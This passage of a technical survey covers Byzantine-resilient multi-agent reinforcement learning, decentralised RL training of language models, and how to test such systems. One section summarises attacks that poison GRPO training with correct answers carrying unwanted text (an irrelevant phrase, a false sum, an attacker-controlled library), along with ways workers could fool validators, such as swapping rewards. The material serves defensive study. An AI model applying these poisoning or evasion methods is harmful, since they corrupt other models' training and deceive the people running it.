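where $v_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest neighbourhood in the network and Δ is the smallest positive gap. The division by $v_i$ is the gain from sharing the exploration. But the first term, multiplied out, contains $\ln^2 T$, while a lone agent's bound contains only $\ln T$. The group's bound is therefore lower only if $v_i$ exceeds about $\ln T/(1-2\alpha)$. For 50,000 steps and α = 0.3, that means about 27 agents per neighbourhood.

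The constants raise this number further. If ten fully linked agents used the published λ with ten arms, 50,000 steps and α = 0.3, the first epoch would last about 17,700 steps and the second would not finish before the run ended. The theorem therefore gives little information about runs of this length.

Hu and colleagues tested DeMABAR in a network with two Byzantine agents and at most one in each honest agent's neighbourhood. In one attack, the Byzantine agents reversed the ranking of the arms, for instance by reporting 0.1 for an arm with a reward of 0.9, and exaggerated how often they had tried each one. In the other, they added random errors. DeMABAR had lower regret than all the other methods, including the resilient UCB algorithm of Zhu and colleagues.

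However, a method called IND-FTRL, in which each agent learns alone, did about as well as DeMABAR. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small to show the benefit of cooperation. Another possible reason is that the rewards had little noise. Each arm's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.01, while the arms' averages ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, so one try was enough to tell most arms apart. A fairer test of cooperation would use noisier rewards and a larger network.

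### Messages, links and discarded information

Resilience also requires extra communication. The table shows how much each method uses with 13 agents and F = 1, unless a row lists a different F. Trimmed critics and FRAC-MARL, the method that compares relayed copies, use the network with three hubs. The DecByzPG figure assumes ten agreement rounds.

| Method | Rounds per update | Messages per update | Links | Honest information it may discard |
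|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed critics | 1 | 66 | 33 | At least 1 of the 3 values an ordinary agent receives, per coordinate |
| FRAC-MARL, for link attacks | 2 | 132, with 522 relayed copies | 33 | None |
| ByzPG, with a trusted server | 1 or 2 | 13 or 26 | 13 to the server | Depends on the aggregation rule |
| DecByzPG, F = 3 | 11 | 1,716 | 78 | Up to 3 parameter vectors in each agreement round |
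| Resilient UCB | 1 | 52 | 26 | Up to 2 averages per arm, besides those with too few tries |
| DeMABAR, all agents linked | 1 per epoch | 156 | 78 | Up to a share 2α of the averages |

In a group of 13, it takes $13 \times 12 = 156$ messages for every agent to send one to every other. DecByzPG needs one such round for the gradients and more for agreement. If a policy has 10,000 parameters of four bytes each, one gradient round and ten agreement rounds send about 69 megabytes per iteration. Under the worst attacks, halving the disagreement ten times can take six or seven times as many agreement rounds, or more than 10,000 messages. Jordan and colleagues warn that the added communication could outweigh the savings in trajectories if the number of rounds grew faster than logarithmically.

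FRAC-MARL needs fewer links than a fully connected network but sends more data. Under Lee and Panagou's definition of relaying, each of the three hubs forwards 12 parameter vectors to each of its 12 neighbours in the second round. Including the vectors that ordinary agents forward and those sent in the first round, the network carries 588 vectors per step, nearly four times as many as if every agent sent its own vector directly to every other. This suits a team with few links but enough bandwidth on each.

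The bandit methods send much less data because a message contains only two numbers per arm. However, the resilient UCB algorithm sends messages at every step, so 50,000 steps require 50,000 communication rounds. DeMABAR needs at most 13 rounds for the same number of steps, but its agents act on old estimates until the epoch ends.

### Setting F too high or too low

If F is too high, agents discard honest information that they could have used. Suppose an agent with 12 neighbours uses the resilient UCB algorithm with κ = 1, and all the neighbours have enough experience. Its regret bound, as a share of UCB1's, depends on F:

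| F | Averages kept from neighbours | Regret bound as a share of UCB1's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 28% |
| 3 | 6 | 31% |
| 5 | 2 | 44% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% |

The loss of speed is small at low F, but at F = 6 the agent learns alone. In DeMABAR, the factor $1/(1-2\alpha)$ rises from 1.25 at α = 0.1 to 5 at α = 0.4. DecByzPG is more sensitive because its step size depends on the assumed faulty fraction. Even if none of 13 agents is Byzantine, planning for three raises the number of trajectories guaranteed to be enough for each agent at ε = 0.1 from 77 to 1,690, a factor of 22.

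FRAC-MARL needs more links as F rises. With 13 agents, the hub design needs 33 links for F = 1, 50 for F = 2 and 63 for F = 3. When agents have private rewards and trim each other's critics, a high F reduces accuracy as well as speed, because agents with unusual rewards lose influence even if no agent sends false values.

If F is too low, the guarantee usually fails altogether. Suppose an agent using the resilient UCB algorithm has four neighbours and F = 1, but two of the neighbours are Byzantine. The best arm gives an average reward of 0.5 and the other arm 0.4. Both Byzantine neighbours report 0 for the best arm and claim to have tried it often. Trimming removes one 0 and one honest 0.5, so the agent averages the remaining 0 and 0.5 with its own 0.5, and estimates 0.33. It then mostly picks the worse arm. Over 100,000 steps it loses roughly 9,000 or more in reward, whereas a lone agent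 using UCB1 is guaranteed to lose at most about 920 on average.

Other methods fail in a similar way. If an agent in DecByzPG averages 11 of 13 vectors when three are false, it must include at least one false vector, which can be arbitrarily far from the true ones. In FRAC-MARL with three routes between two agents and F = 1, two matching forged copies outvote the true one.

DeMABAR tolerates a low α in one case. If an adversary falsifies the rewards that agents observe but not their messages, and affects a larger share of agents than planned, the regret bound grows only by a term of order

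$$\frac{C}{(1-2\alpha)\,v_{\min}},$$

where $C$ is the total size of the false changes to the rewards. The damage fades because later epochs use fresh rewards. This does not protect against Byzantine agents, which can lie in every epoch and so have no limit on $C$.

In a shared task, setting F somewhat too high is therefore usually safer than setting it too low. An agent can reduce the risk further by comparing the group's policy with its own. With private rewards, an agent can't make this check, and the designer has to weigh the risk of an attack against a loss of accuracy that occurs even when there is no attack.

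### Which costs are unavoidable

The four reports from the private-reward setting proved that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Much less has been proven about the loss of speed. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that a lone bandit learner's regret must grow at least in proportion to $\ln T$. Even honest agents that share every reward can at best divide this minimum regret by their number, and they cannot rely on Byzantine agents to help.

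Zhu and colleagues state a stricter lower bound, in which the regret of an agent with $N$ neighbours is at least of order $\ln T/(N-2F+1)$. But they assume in the proof that the agent discards $2F$ of the reports, as their own filter does, so the bound applies only to algorithms with that filter. Hu and colleagues cite it as a general limit, which would make the factor $1/(1-2\alpha)$ unavoidable, but this remains unproven. They also call it an open question whether DeMABAR's extra factor of $\ln T$ is necessary.

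The limit of four on the saving from the resilient UCB algorithm comes from a loose step in the proof. That step allows one neighbour to have half the total weight, but trimming keeps every agent's weight at or below $1/(b+1)$.

But a group with a fixed share of Byzantine agents cannot keep reducing each agent's exploration by adding more agents. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.6, and 30 per cent of a huge group is Byzantine. Each honest agent tries the arm once. If the probability is 0.5, honest reports of 1 make up 35 per cent of all reports, and the Byzantine agents can add another 15 per cent. If it is 0.6, honest reports of 1 make up 42 per cent, and the Byzantine agents can add 8 per cent. Half of all reports are then 1 in both cases, so even a million agents cannot tell which probability is correct. Each honest agent must try the arm roughly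 30 times before the honest averages cluster closely enough to reveal the false reports.

In general, each agent needs on the order of $\alpha^2/\Delta^2$ tries of its own, however large the group is. DeMABAR's bound omits this minimum, so it cannot hold for arbitrarily large neighbourhoods. The proof treats the weights of the honest reports as fixed in advance, but liars can see those reports and then influence which ones the filter drops. Because the constant in λ is large, this problem matters only for enormous neighbourhoods.

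The same reasoning suggests a minimum of order $\alpha^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories per agent for policy gradients. For three Byzantine agents among 13 and ε = 0.01, this minimum is about 530 trajectories with all constants set to one, compared with 15 million in the DecByzPG bound. Most of the difference comes from the terms with $1/\varepsilon^4$. Jordan and colleagues' sample bounds are upper limits, so a better method might avoid these terms.

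## Training language models by reinforcement learning on untrusted machines

A gradient is hard to check because it comes from private trials that nobody else can repeat. DecByzPG and similar methods can therefore only limit the influence of gradients that might be false. In reinforcement learning for language models, machines can instead exchange written answers, which a receiver can check individually. Developers have used this to let strangers' computers take part in training.

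### Learning from groups of answers

Here the model is the policy, a question is the state, and a complete answer is the action. The model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For maths and programming tasks, a program can compute the reward, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

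$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The policy-gradient update then applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

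Answers take up much less space than gradients. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a model whose parameters fill 62 gigabytes, and a gradient has one entry per parameter. Each round used 4,096 answers, which would fill only about 160 megabytes even at 10,000 tokens each and four bytes per token.

### Which parts still need a server

The company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers' machines generated the answers used for training, which took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the model. But a trusted cluster made all the updates, and trusted validators checked the volunteers' work.

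RL Swarm, a platform from Gensyn, has no central trainer. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes its training method, Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO). Each participant trains its own model and sends others its questions, solutions and answers as plain text. It learns from a mixture of its own and other participants' answers, using rewards it computes itself. The models may differ in size and design.

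| Task | INTELLECT-2 | RL Swarm with SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | Volunteers | Every participant |
| Computing rewards | Volunteers | Every participant, for the answers it uses |
| Checking other machines' work | Trusted validators | Every participant, by its own rules |
| Updating the model | Trusted cluster | Every participant, for its own model |
| Passing on results | Trusted relay servers | Participants, directly |
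| Coordination | Central servers, plus a shared ledger | Participants |

SAPO is thus much closer to learning without a server. But its senders also supply the correct solutions, so a receiver that cannot check a solution itself must trust the sender about the reward too.

Sharing helps most with hard questions. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) gives the probability that at least one other participant solves a question as

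$$1 - \prod_{m \ne n}(1-p_m)^K,$$

where $n$ is the learner, $p_m$ is participant $m$'s chance of success with one answer, and each participant writes $K$ answers. If eight participants each succeed 2 per cent of the time and write eight answers, a lone learner finds a correct answer in 15 per cent of cases, while its seven peers find at least one in 68 per cent.

Amico and colleagues tested SAPO with eight small models on nine kinds of reasoning task. Models that trained on equal numbers of their own question groups and groups from other models collected 94 per cent more total reward than models that learned alone. Part of this gain may come from selection, because the sharing models could discard outside groups they could not learn from, while the models that learned alone had to use everything they wrote. When three-quarters of the groups came from other models, the total reward was lower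 and performance fluctuated. Amico and colleagues suggest that weaker participants were holding back stronger ones, although none was hostile.

The paper also reports a public trial with thousands of participants, in which a judge program controlled by the developers measured progress. After about 175 rounds, one small model did better in the swarm than alone, but a stronger one gained nothing. The trial did not filter answers from untrusted participants, which the paper leaves to future work.

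Some later training has used more conventional hardware. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes a 106-billion-parameter successor that Prime Intellect trained on 512 data-centre GPUs. Sacra's investor profile *Prime Intellect* reports that in October 2026 Prime Intellect's hosted training service used GPUs that the company managed. An undated notice on Gensyn's *RL Swarm* page says that no official swarms are running, though people can join community-owned ones.

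Work with untrusted machines has continued, however. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system in which outside machines use 7-billion-parameter models to generate answers, and validators check which version of the model each machine used.

### Checking an answer by recomputing it

INTELLECT-2 uses a method from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) to check whether a machine ran the right model. The check uses the last hidden state, a long list of numbers that a language model computes before it chooses a token. A different model or prompt gives different numbers.

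1. While the worker writes an answer, it takes the last hidden state once every 32 tokens and selects the 128 numbers of greatest magnitude.
2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The worker sends this proof with the answer.
3. The validator gives the question and finished answer to its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, whereas the worker had to produce them one by one.
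4. The validator selects the 128 largest numbers from its own hidden state and compares them with the proof.
5. It rejects the answer if the differences exceed fixed limits.

The comparison must allow for small errors, because different GPUs round numbers differently. TOPLOC compares only the large numbers, which rounding affects least. A computer stores each number as a multiplier, called the mantissa, times two raised to an exponent. TOPLOC allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ. Where the exponents match, it also limits the mean and median differences between the mantissas.

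In the tests, honest workers with different GPUs and software had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes, but they chose the limits after looking at the error statistics from these experiments, so the experiments are not an independent test of those limits.

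The hardware tests used 400 prompts and three models. Even if these counted as 1,200 independent trials, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.25 per cent. At that rate, validators that checked everything would wrongly reject about ten of INTELLECT-2's 4,096 answers in a round. The published error measurements show rounding errors growing slowly with sequence length, but they only go up to about 2,000 tokens, while INTELLECT-2 allowed up to 32,000.

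Creating and validating the proofs takes little time. For a model with 13 billion parameters, creating the proof takes 0.26 milliseconds per token, and each validation takes 81 milliseconds. A cryptographic alternative, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to create a proof and 803 seconds to validate it. In INTELLECT-2, making proofs slowed the workers by about 1 per cent. Validation usually took less than a minute, partly because validators checked only a random sample of the submitted data.

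### Why checking changes the defence

Robust aggregation judges each message by comparing it with others, so it needs a limit on the share of dishonest participants. A validator with its own copy of the model can check each submission directly and needs no such limit. If nine out of ten workers submit the output of a different model, the validator can reject their submissions and train on the rest. The false work wastes time but does not skew an average.

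This holds only for cheating that a check can detect. TOPLOC can show that the right model processed an answer, but not that the model wrote it. Ong and colleagues note that a worker could have a small model write the text and use the large one only to create the proof. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check the probabilities that the large model assigns to the tokens, because text from a smaller model contains many tokens to which the large model assigns very low probability.

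Other checks stop workers from ending answers early to save computing time or picking easy questions. A worker's address, the round and the number of files it has submitted determine its questions, so a validator can work out which ones the worker should have answered. The worker can still generate many answers to a question and submit the one that suits it best, which biases the selection even though each submitted answer is genuine.

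Ong and colleagues also warn that their method may miss small changes to a prompt or slight further training of a model. A worker with slightly outdated parameters might therefore pass the check. This would probably do little harm, because answers generated with parameters up to four updates old did not slow learning in a test with a smaller model.

The rewards have weaker protection. Prime Intellect says the workers also compute them, and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues list for these values is that they fall within a permitted range. A worker that swaps the rewards 0 and 1 passes this check, because both values are within the range. The swap changes $\mu$ to $1-\mu$ and leaves $\sigma$ the same, so every advantage changes sign. The trainer could recompute the rewards itself, which is easy for maths, but for programming tasks it means running strangers' code on a trusted machine.

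Random checks also rely on punishment. INTELLECT-2 penalises and expels a worker when validators reject one of its files. If validators check one file in ten, a worker that fakes every file gets nine through on average before being caught. The penalty may deter someone who wants payment, but a saboteur may accept expulsion in order to get nine bad files through.

### Attacks that use correct answers

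An answer can solve its task and still teach the model something harmful. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed this for GRPO without a central trainer in *Hail to the Thief*. Two of the three work at Gensyn, the developer of RL Swarm. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if the final result is correct, the model also learns any unwanted text that came before it.

The main experiments used four models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them hostile. They wrote 12 answers to each of 32 questions per round and trained for 100 rounds. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and measured how often the honest models picked up the unwanted behaviour.

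| Unwanted behaviour | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|
| Adding a fixed, irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds |
| Stating a false sum | About 90% |
| Using an outside software library the attacker might control | Over 50% |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled |

The attacks are strongest when honest models rarely succeed. Suppose a quarter of a group's answers are hostile but correct. If all the honest answers are wrong, each hostile answer receives an advantage of 1.73. If 80 per cent of the honest answers are correct, the advantage falls to 0.42, and correct honest answers receive the same advantage. Most attacks on a model with 3 billion parameters took longer to work, which is consistent with this.

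Attacks fail at very small hostile shares if everyone answers the same questions. When each participant instead chooses its own questions and writes the whole group of answers to each, an attacker's answers don't compete with anyone else's, and the false-sum attack worked almost as well at lower hostile shares. INTELLECT-2's rule for assigning questions removes part of this advantage. Hiding the correct solutions from participants did not help, because attackers could predict them well enough.

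Discarding answers with unusual rewards, as a robust aggregation rule might, would be a poor defence, because correct answers that are rare early in training are outliers, and honest models most need to learn from them. Blagoev and colleagues also tried penalising models for moving away from their original behaviour, but this gave little protection and slowed honest learning.

### Two ways to filter answers

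If all participants have the same model, each can test whether that model could have written an incoming answer. Blagoev and colleagues required every token to be among the 50 most probable at its position. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the outside library, but not the false sum, probably because the wrong digit was still among the 50 most probable tokens. It also did not stop the long answers, which the model itself had generated.

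A receiver could check answers more strictly by reproducing them token by token if every machine computed identical results and used a prescribed random seed. This would prevent a worker from choosing among several genuine answers. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes software for reproducible evaluation across different hardware. But in a swarm of different models, a receiver would need a copy of each sender's model to reproduce its answers.

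The alternative is to have a separate language model judge every answer. The reward becomes

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{task}} \times r_i^{\text{judge}},$$

where the second factor is 0 if the judge objects and 1 otherwise. This stopped the phrase and the library completely. The false sum spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it, and the long answers got through. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to each task. INTELLECT-2 already has something similar, because its reward falls by 0.3 for every 1,000 tokens above or below a target length.

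The next table shows what share of answers different judges accepted.

| Judge | False sum | Irrelevant phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, explains its decision | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, decision only | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion, explains its decision | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion, explains its decision | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught most attacks also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. This is worse than losing them, because a reward of 0 trains the model to avoid correct answers. A bigger judge is not always safer, since the largest one often failed to detect the irrelevant phrase.

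None of the attackers adapted to these defences. Blagoev and colleagues note that an attacker could try to manipulate the judge through the answer itself, and leave this to future work. Using the model in training as its own judge failed even without such an attack. The model received no reward for its judging decisions, and it ended up accepting everything.

### Learning without a convergence proof

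INTELLECT-2, SAPO and the two filters have no convergence proof. Even perfect verification would only make an attacked run behave like one without an attack, much as counting copies does in FRAC-MARL. That would not guarantee convergence, because GRPO on a large network may fail even without an attacker.

Jaghouar and colleagues saw this in their preliminary runs. After about 150 steps, the models' choices of tokens became more random again, and training collapsed soon afterwards. Limiting the size of individual updates delayed the problem but did not remove it. The final model scored 78.8 on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, up from 76.6 for the model it started from, and 81.5 on a test of following instructions, down from 83.4. The volunteers' answers were good enough to train on, but these scores are only weak evidence of resistance to sabotage.

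## Testing whether a system is resilient

If a system has no convergence proof, tests are the only evidence that it is resilient. Systems with a proof need tests too, because they often use neural networks, constant step sizes or unreliable links, which the theorems do not cover. A test can show that a system fails under a particular attack, but not that it would survive all others.

### The steps of a test

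1. Write down which faults the system should survive, how many of them, and what counts as a pass. A tester who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any system pass.
2. Check the network and the aggregation rule before any training, for example by giving the rule several honest messages and an absurd one. Some programming errors do no harm until somebody attacks. A geometric median that squares its distances, for instance, computes a plain average.
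3. Train without an attack, to learn what the system can achieve and how much the results vary by chance.
4. Attack the system with its defence switched off, to find out whether the attack does any damage.
5. Repeat the attack with the defence switched on and change nothing else. If the learning rate changes as well, nobody can tell which change made the difference.
6. Tune the attack to the defence, because most fault models assume that attackers know the algorithm.
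7. Vary the number of faulty agents from zero to beyond the guaranteed limit, to see where performance drops and how suddenly.
8. Repeat the most informative runs with the delays, lost messages and differing environments of the real system. In DecByzPG, an honest agent whose message fails to arrive counts as Byzantine. Suppose three of 13 agents are already faulty and each honest agent fails to deliver its messages in 1 per cent of rounds. The team then has more than three faults in about 10 per cent of rounds.

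### Four runs to compare

The smallest useful comparison has four runs: a team without an attack, an attacked team without a defence, an attacked team with the defence, and one agent alone. If $R$ is the return that each run reaches after the same number of trials per agent, the share of the damage that the defence prevents is

$$\frac{R_{\text{defended}}-R_{\text{undefended}}}{R_{\text{no attack}}-R_{\text{undefended}}}.$$

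If a team's return is 480 without an attack, 80 under attack with no defence, and 440 under attack with the defence, then the defence prevents 90 per cent of the damage. But an agent that can reach 460 by learning alone should still stay out of the team.

If the attack does no damage, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless. This happened in Jordan and colleagues' CartPole tests, where an undefended team performed well despite agents that acted at random. Passing such a test doesn't show that a defence works, but failing it is still informative because the defence itself can do damage. In the image-classification tests, for example, the small lies that barely affected plain averaging lowered IOS's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

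Researchers should do the run without an attack twice, once with the defence on and once with it off. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data. Researchers should report how well an attack succeeds, how stable that success is over time, and any loss on the ordinary task, instead of a single figure at the end of training.

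The comparison also depends on the size of the unattacked team. If three agents in a team of 13 are faulty, only ten contribute, so a run with just those ten makes it possible to distinguish the damage caused by lies from the effect of losing three helpers. With private rewards, the unattacked run must also leave the faulty agents' rewards out of the team's goal. The run with one agent alone then has a different purpose. That agent cannot learn the team's average reward, so the run shows what happens when an agent pursues only its own reward.

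### Attacks and what each one tests

| Attack | What the faulty agents do | What a tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Crash or stop sending | Whether honest agents keep working or wait for ever |
| Noise | Send large random values | Whether the rule removes obvious outliers |
| Constant false value | Send the same value in every round | Whether a stubborn agent can pull the team towards it |
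| Cancellation | Bring the average of all messages close to zero | Whether attackers can stall learning |
| Wrong direction | Turn the combined update away from its proper direction | Whether the rule notices more than size and distance |
| Small consistent lies | Stay inside the accepted range and always err the same way | How much bias builds up |
| Different lies | Send high values to some neighbours and low ones to others | Whether attackers can keep honest agents apart |
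| Late start | Behave honestly at first, then attack | Whether the defence relies on past behaviour, and whether the team can recover |

The same attack can be easy or hard to detect, depending on the ratio of honest to faulty agents. To cancel the gradients of 12 honest agents, one faulty agent has to send a gradient 12 times as long as their average, in the opposite direction. If five faulty agents face eight honest ones, each needs to send a gradient only 1.6 times as long as the honest average, which is harder to detect.

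Small, consistent lies matter most when rewards are private, because an honest agent with an unusual reward sends similar messages. A tester can create these lies by finding the range of honest values in each round and sending a value just inside one end of it.

*SoK* (2025) presents a benchmark with more than 32 attacks and defences for federated learning, so testers don't have to program every attack from scratch. But attacks in which an agent sends different false messages to different neighbours don't apply in a benchmark built around a server, so anyone testing a decentralised system has to add them.

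### An attack that changes direction

A tester who used only older attacks would miss weaknesses that the Normalized attack of Fang and colleagues exposes. In every round, the attacker works out the update the server would compute if everyone were honest. It then looks for false updates that turn the server's result as far as possible from the direction of that honest update, and adjusts the length of the false updates separately.

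Nine of 30 agents were Byzantine in the main experiments. On CartPole, where the highest possible return is 500, the server-based method FedPG-BR reached 500 without an attack and 101.4 under the Normalized attack. On LunarLander, the return of the coordinate-wise median method fell from 219.3 to −33.3. Of the five attacks compared, only the Normalized attack substantially damaged FedPG-BR on all three tasks, so FedPG-BR would have passed a test that used only the other four.

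The default attacker knows every agent's update. When the attacker knew only the updates of its own nine agents and had to estimate the rest, FedPG-BR scored 242.6, still less than half its score without an attack. The attack also worked when it started halfway through training.

Fang and colleagues propose an ensemble defence that divides the agents into groups by a fixed function of their identity numbers. Each group trains its own policy with a robust aggregation rule. The ensemble then chooses each action by a vote among the trained policies, or by the geometric median of their actions if actions are continuous. With five groups, FedPG-BR scored 500 on CartPole under the Normalized attack.

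The theorem behind the ensemble covers far fewer faults than the experiment does. It assumes that one Byzantine agent can spoil its whole group. If all five policies would choose the same action without an attack, two spoiled groups cannot change the result, but if the policies would split three to two, the theorem covers no Byzantine agents. For continuous actions, two spoiled groups can move the result by up to six times the largest distance between one policy's action and the ensemble's original choice.

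Nine Byzantine agents could spoil all five groups in the sense of the theorem, so the ensemble's good result must depend on the rules inside the groups. Fang and colleagues' tests support this, because the ensemble remained vulnerable when its groups used plain averaging. FedPG-BR needs an honest majority. If the 30 agents are divided at random into groups of six, the chance that at least three groups lack an honest majority is only about 0.6 per cent with nine Byzantine agents, but about 34 per cent with 12. The ensemble also did well with 12, but a tester should try many different divisions before relying on that result.

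An attacker who can choose identity numbers can put three agents in each of three groups without relying on chance. The paper's attacks target the combined updates, not the vote, so they do not test this weakness.

The ensemble also loses much of the benefit of sharing, because each policy learns only from one group's trials. For the theorem to cover three Byzantine agents, a team of 13 would need seven groups: six of two agents and one of a single agent.

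### When faulty agents act instead of lying

Agents that share an environment need another kind of test, because faulty agents can do damage without sending false messages. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study a team with a central policy that assigns an action to every agent. An unknown, fixed set of agents sees the assigned actions and may secretly take different ones. The learner sees the assigned actions, the state and the reward, but not the actions the agents took.

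The learner wants a policy $\pi$ with a high guaranteed return $W(\pi)$, meaning its return against the worst possible behaviour of the faulty agents. Let $v^*$ be the best guaranteed return of any policy and $m$ the expected return under the attack that actually takes place. Then

$$v^* - W(\pi) = \big(v^*-m\big) + \big(m-W(\pi)\big).$$

The learner can estimate $m$ from experience, but it cannot observe the last bracket, the response gap, which measures how much worse the attack could have been.

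Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can close this gap from such observations alone. Their proof has the same structure as this simple case. A robot has to take one of two corridors, and a faulty teammate could block one of them but never does. Every trip succeeds, so the robot can't learn from experience which corridor is always safe. Whatever rule it uses to choose, there is a version of the building in which it takes the corridor that can be blocked at least half the time on average.

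Surviving one attack, or years of operation, is no evidence that a system would survive a worse attack that nobody has tried. In a simulator, a tester can search for worse attacks by freezing the team's policy and using reinforcement learning to train the faulty agents to make the team's return as low as possible. Training may miss the worst attack, so the lowest return it finds can be higher than the return the team is guaranteed. The estimate is only as close to that guarantee as the trained attack is to the worst one.

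Test results can also depend on whether the attacker sees the team's plan. Sun and Wang show that a team can do as well with fixed actions as with random ones against an attacker who sees the plan. Random actions can be essential when the attacker must act without seeing it. A tester should try both kinds of attacker, especially if the policy relies on being unpredictable.

Sun and Wang also give a learning algorithm for use during operation. It tries to find a policy that is safe against every possible deviation, without identifying the faulty agents. Over $K$ episodes, its total security loss is at most the sum of the total response gap and a term that grows as $\sqrt K$. With the published constants, the $\sqrt K$ term falls below the trivial bound only after about five million episodes, even for two agents with two actions each in a task with one state and one step. The algorithm also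 needs a planning step for which no fast method is known.

### What to measure

Tests should report the worst honest agent's return alongside the average, because the average can hide one agent's poor result. If nine honest agents reach 500 and the tenth reaches 50, the average is 455, which looks like a small loss.

Disagreement is the largest distance between any two honest agents' parameters. This measure works well for a linear critic, but two neural networks with different parameters can behave identically. A tester can instead compare the probabilities the agents give to each action in a fixed set of test states.

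The third measurement is the distance from the attack-free result. Two training runs may end with different policies even without an attack, so this distance is meaningful only when compared with the usual variation between unattacked runs. For a small task with a known solution, the tester can measure the distance to that solution.

These measurements together show how a system has failed.

| Failure | Honest agents' returns | Disagreement | Distance from the attack-free result |
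|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a wrong value | Low for the team, though some agents may do well | Small | Large |
| Groups that never agree | Often differ between groups | Stays large | Large for at least one group |
| Stalled learning | Stay near the starting level | Often small | Large, with policies still close to where they began |

A stalled team may look like one that is learning a hard task slowly. To tell them apart, the tester can compare the combined update with the average of the honest agents' updates. If the honest average is clearly above zero but the combined update is close to zero, the messages are cancelling each other out.

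### A plan for 13 agents

DecByzPG tolerates at most three faulty agents among 13, so a useful test varies the number of faulty agents from zero to five. The agents should be set to tolerate three in every run, because in operation they would not know the true number, and changing the setting would also change how fast they learn. The test uses LunarLander, and the wrong-direction attack has to be adapted somewhat because each agent combines the updates itself.

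| Stage | Faulty agents | Runs | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 0 | One agent alone, ten honest agents undefended, and 13 honest agents with and without the defence, 10 seeds each | 40 |
| Strength of the attacks | 3 | Undefended team under each of the eight attacks, 3 seeds each | 24 |
| Main test | 3 | Defended team under each of the eight attacks, 10 seeds each | 80 |
| Tuning | 3 | Defended team under 20 variants of the most harmful attack, 2 seeds each | 40 |
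| Range | 1 to 5 | Team with and without the defence under the tuned attack, 10 new seeds each | 100 |
| Beyond the limit | 4 and 5 | Defended team under a huge constant false value, 10 seeds each | 20 |

This makes 304 runs. Jordan and colleagues report that each of their LunarLander experiments took less than 15 hours on a four-core computer. At 15 hours per run, 20 such computers would finish in about nine and a half days. Testing every attack at every number of faulty agents, with and without the defence, would take 840 runs including the baselines, which would take about 26 days on the same 20 computers.

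The range stage needs new seeds because the tuning stage picks the worst of 20 noisy results, which is partly bad luck.

The last stage uses crude attacks again because they become dangerous once there are more faulty agents than the system was designed to tolerate. An agent that plans for three faulty agents has to include at least one false parameter vector in its average in each agreement round if there are four, and at least two if there are five, however absurd the values. Extreme values might do more damage here than carefully chosen false ones, so a tester who used only the latter could wrongly conclude that the system tolerates five faults.

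A reasonable pass mark is that, with up to three faulty agents, the defence prevents at least 90 per cent of the damage to the worst-performing honest agent, and that this agent does better than one that learns alone. Failure would mean that the theorem's guarantee is too weak for this task or that the program does not meet the theorem's assumptions. It would not refute the theorem, which guarantees only a small gradient after enough trials.

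If a system succeeds in all ten runs, each with a different random seed, its true failure rate under that attack could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 runs without a failure.

### How good the published tests are

Three of the more thorough experiments compare as follows.

| Work | Agents and faults | Tasks | Repetition | Attack tuned to the defence | One agent alone |
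|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | 13 agents, 3 Byzantine | 2 | 10 training runs | No | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | 30 to 90 agents, mostly 30 per cent Byzantine, with a server | 3 | 10 test trajectories per result | Yes for single policies, not for the ensemble's vote | No |
| Lee and Panagou, formation task | 10 agents, 1 or 2 attacked links | 1 | 5 training runs | No | No |

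Jordan and colleagues come closest to the four-run comparison, but they report the honest agents' average return, which can hide an agent that has failed. Fang and colleagues use the most demanding attack. Their ten test trajectories show how much a trained policy's return varies, but not how often training fails. Their test with differing environments is mild. It adds random noise to the rewards, and if the noise is new at every step, as the description suggests, all agents still have the same expected rewards.

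The attack in the formation experiment did not adapt to the defence. This is less of a weakness when testing FRAC-MARL, which provably removes any attack within its limit. Adaptive attackers are much more important in tests of trimming and projection, which leave some error that depends on what the attacker sends.

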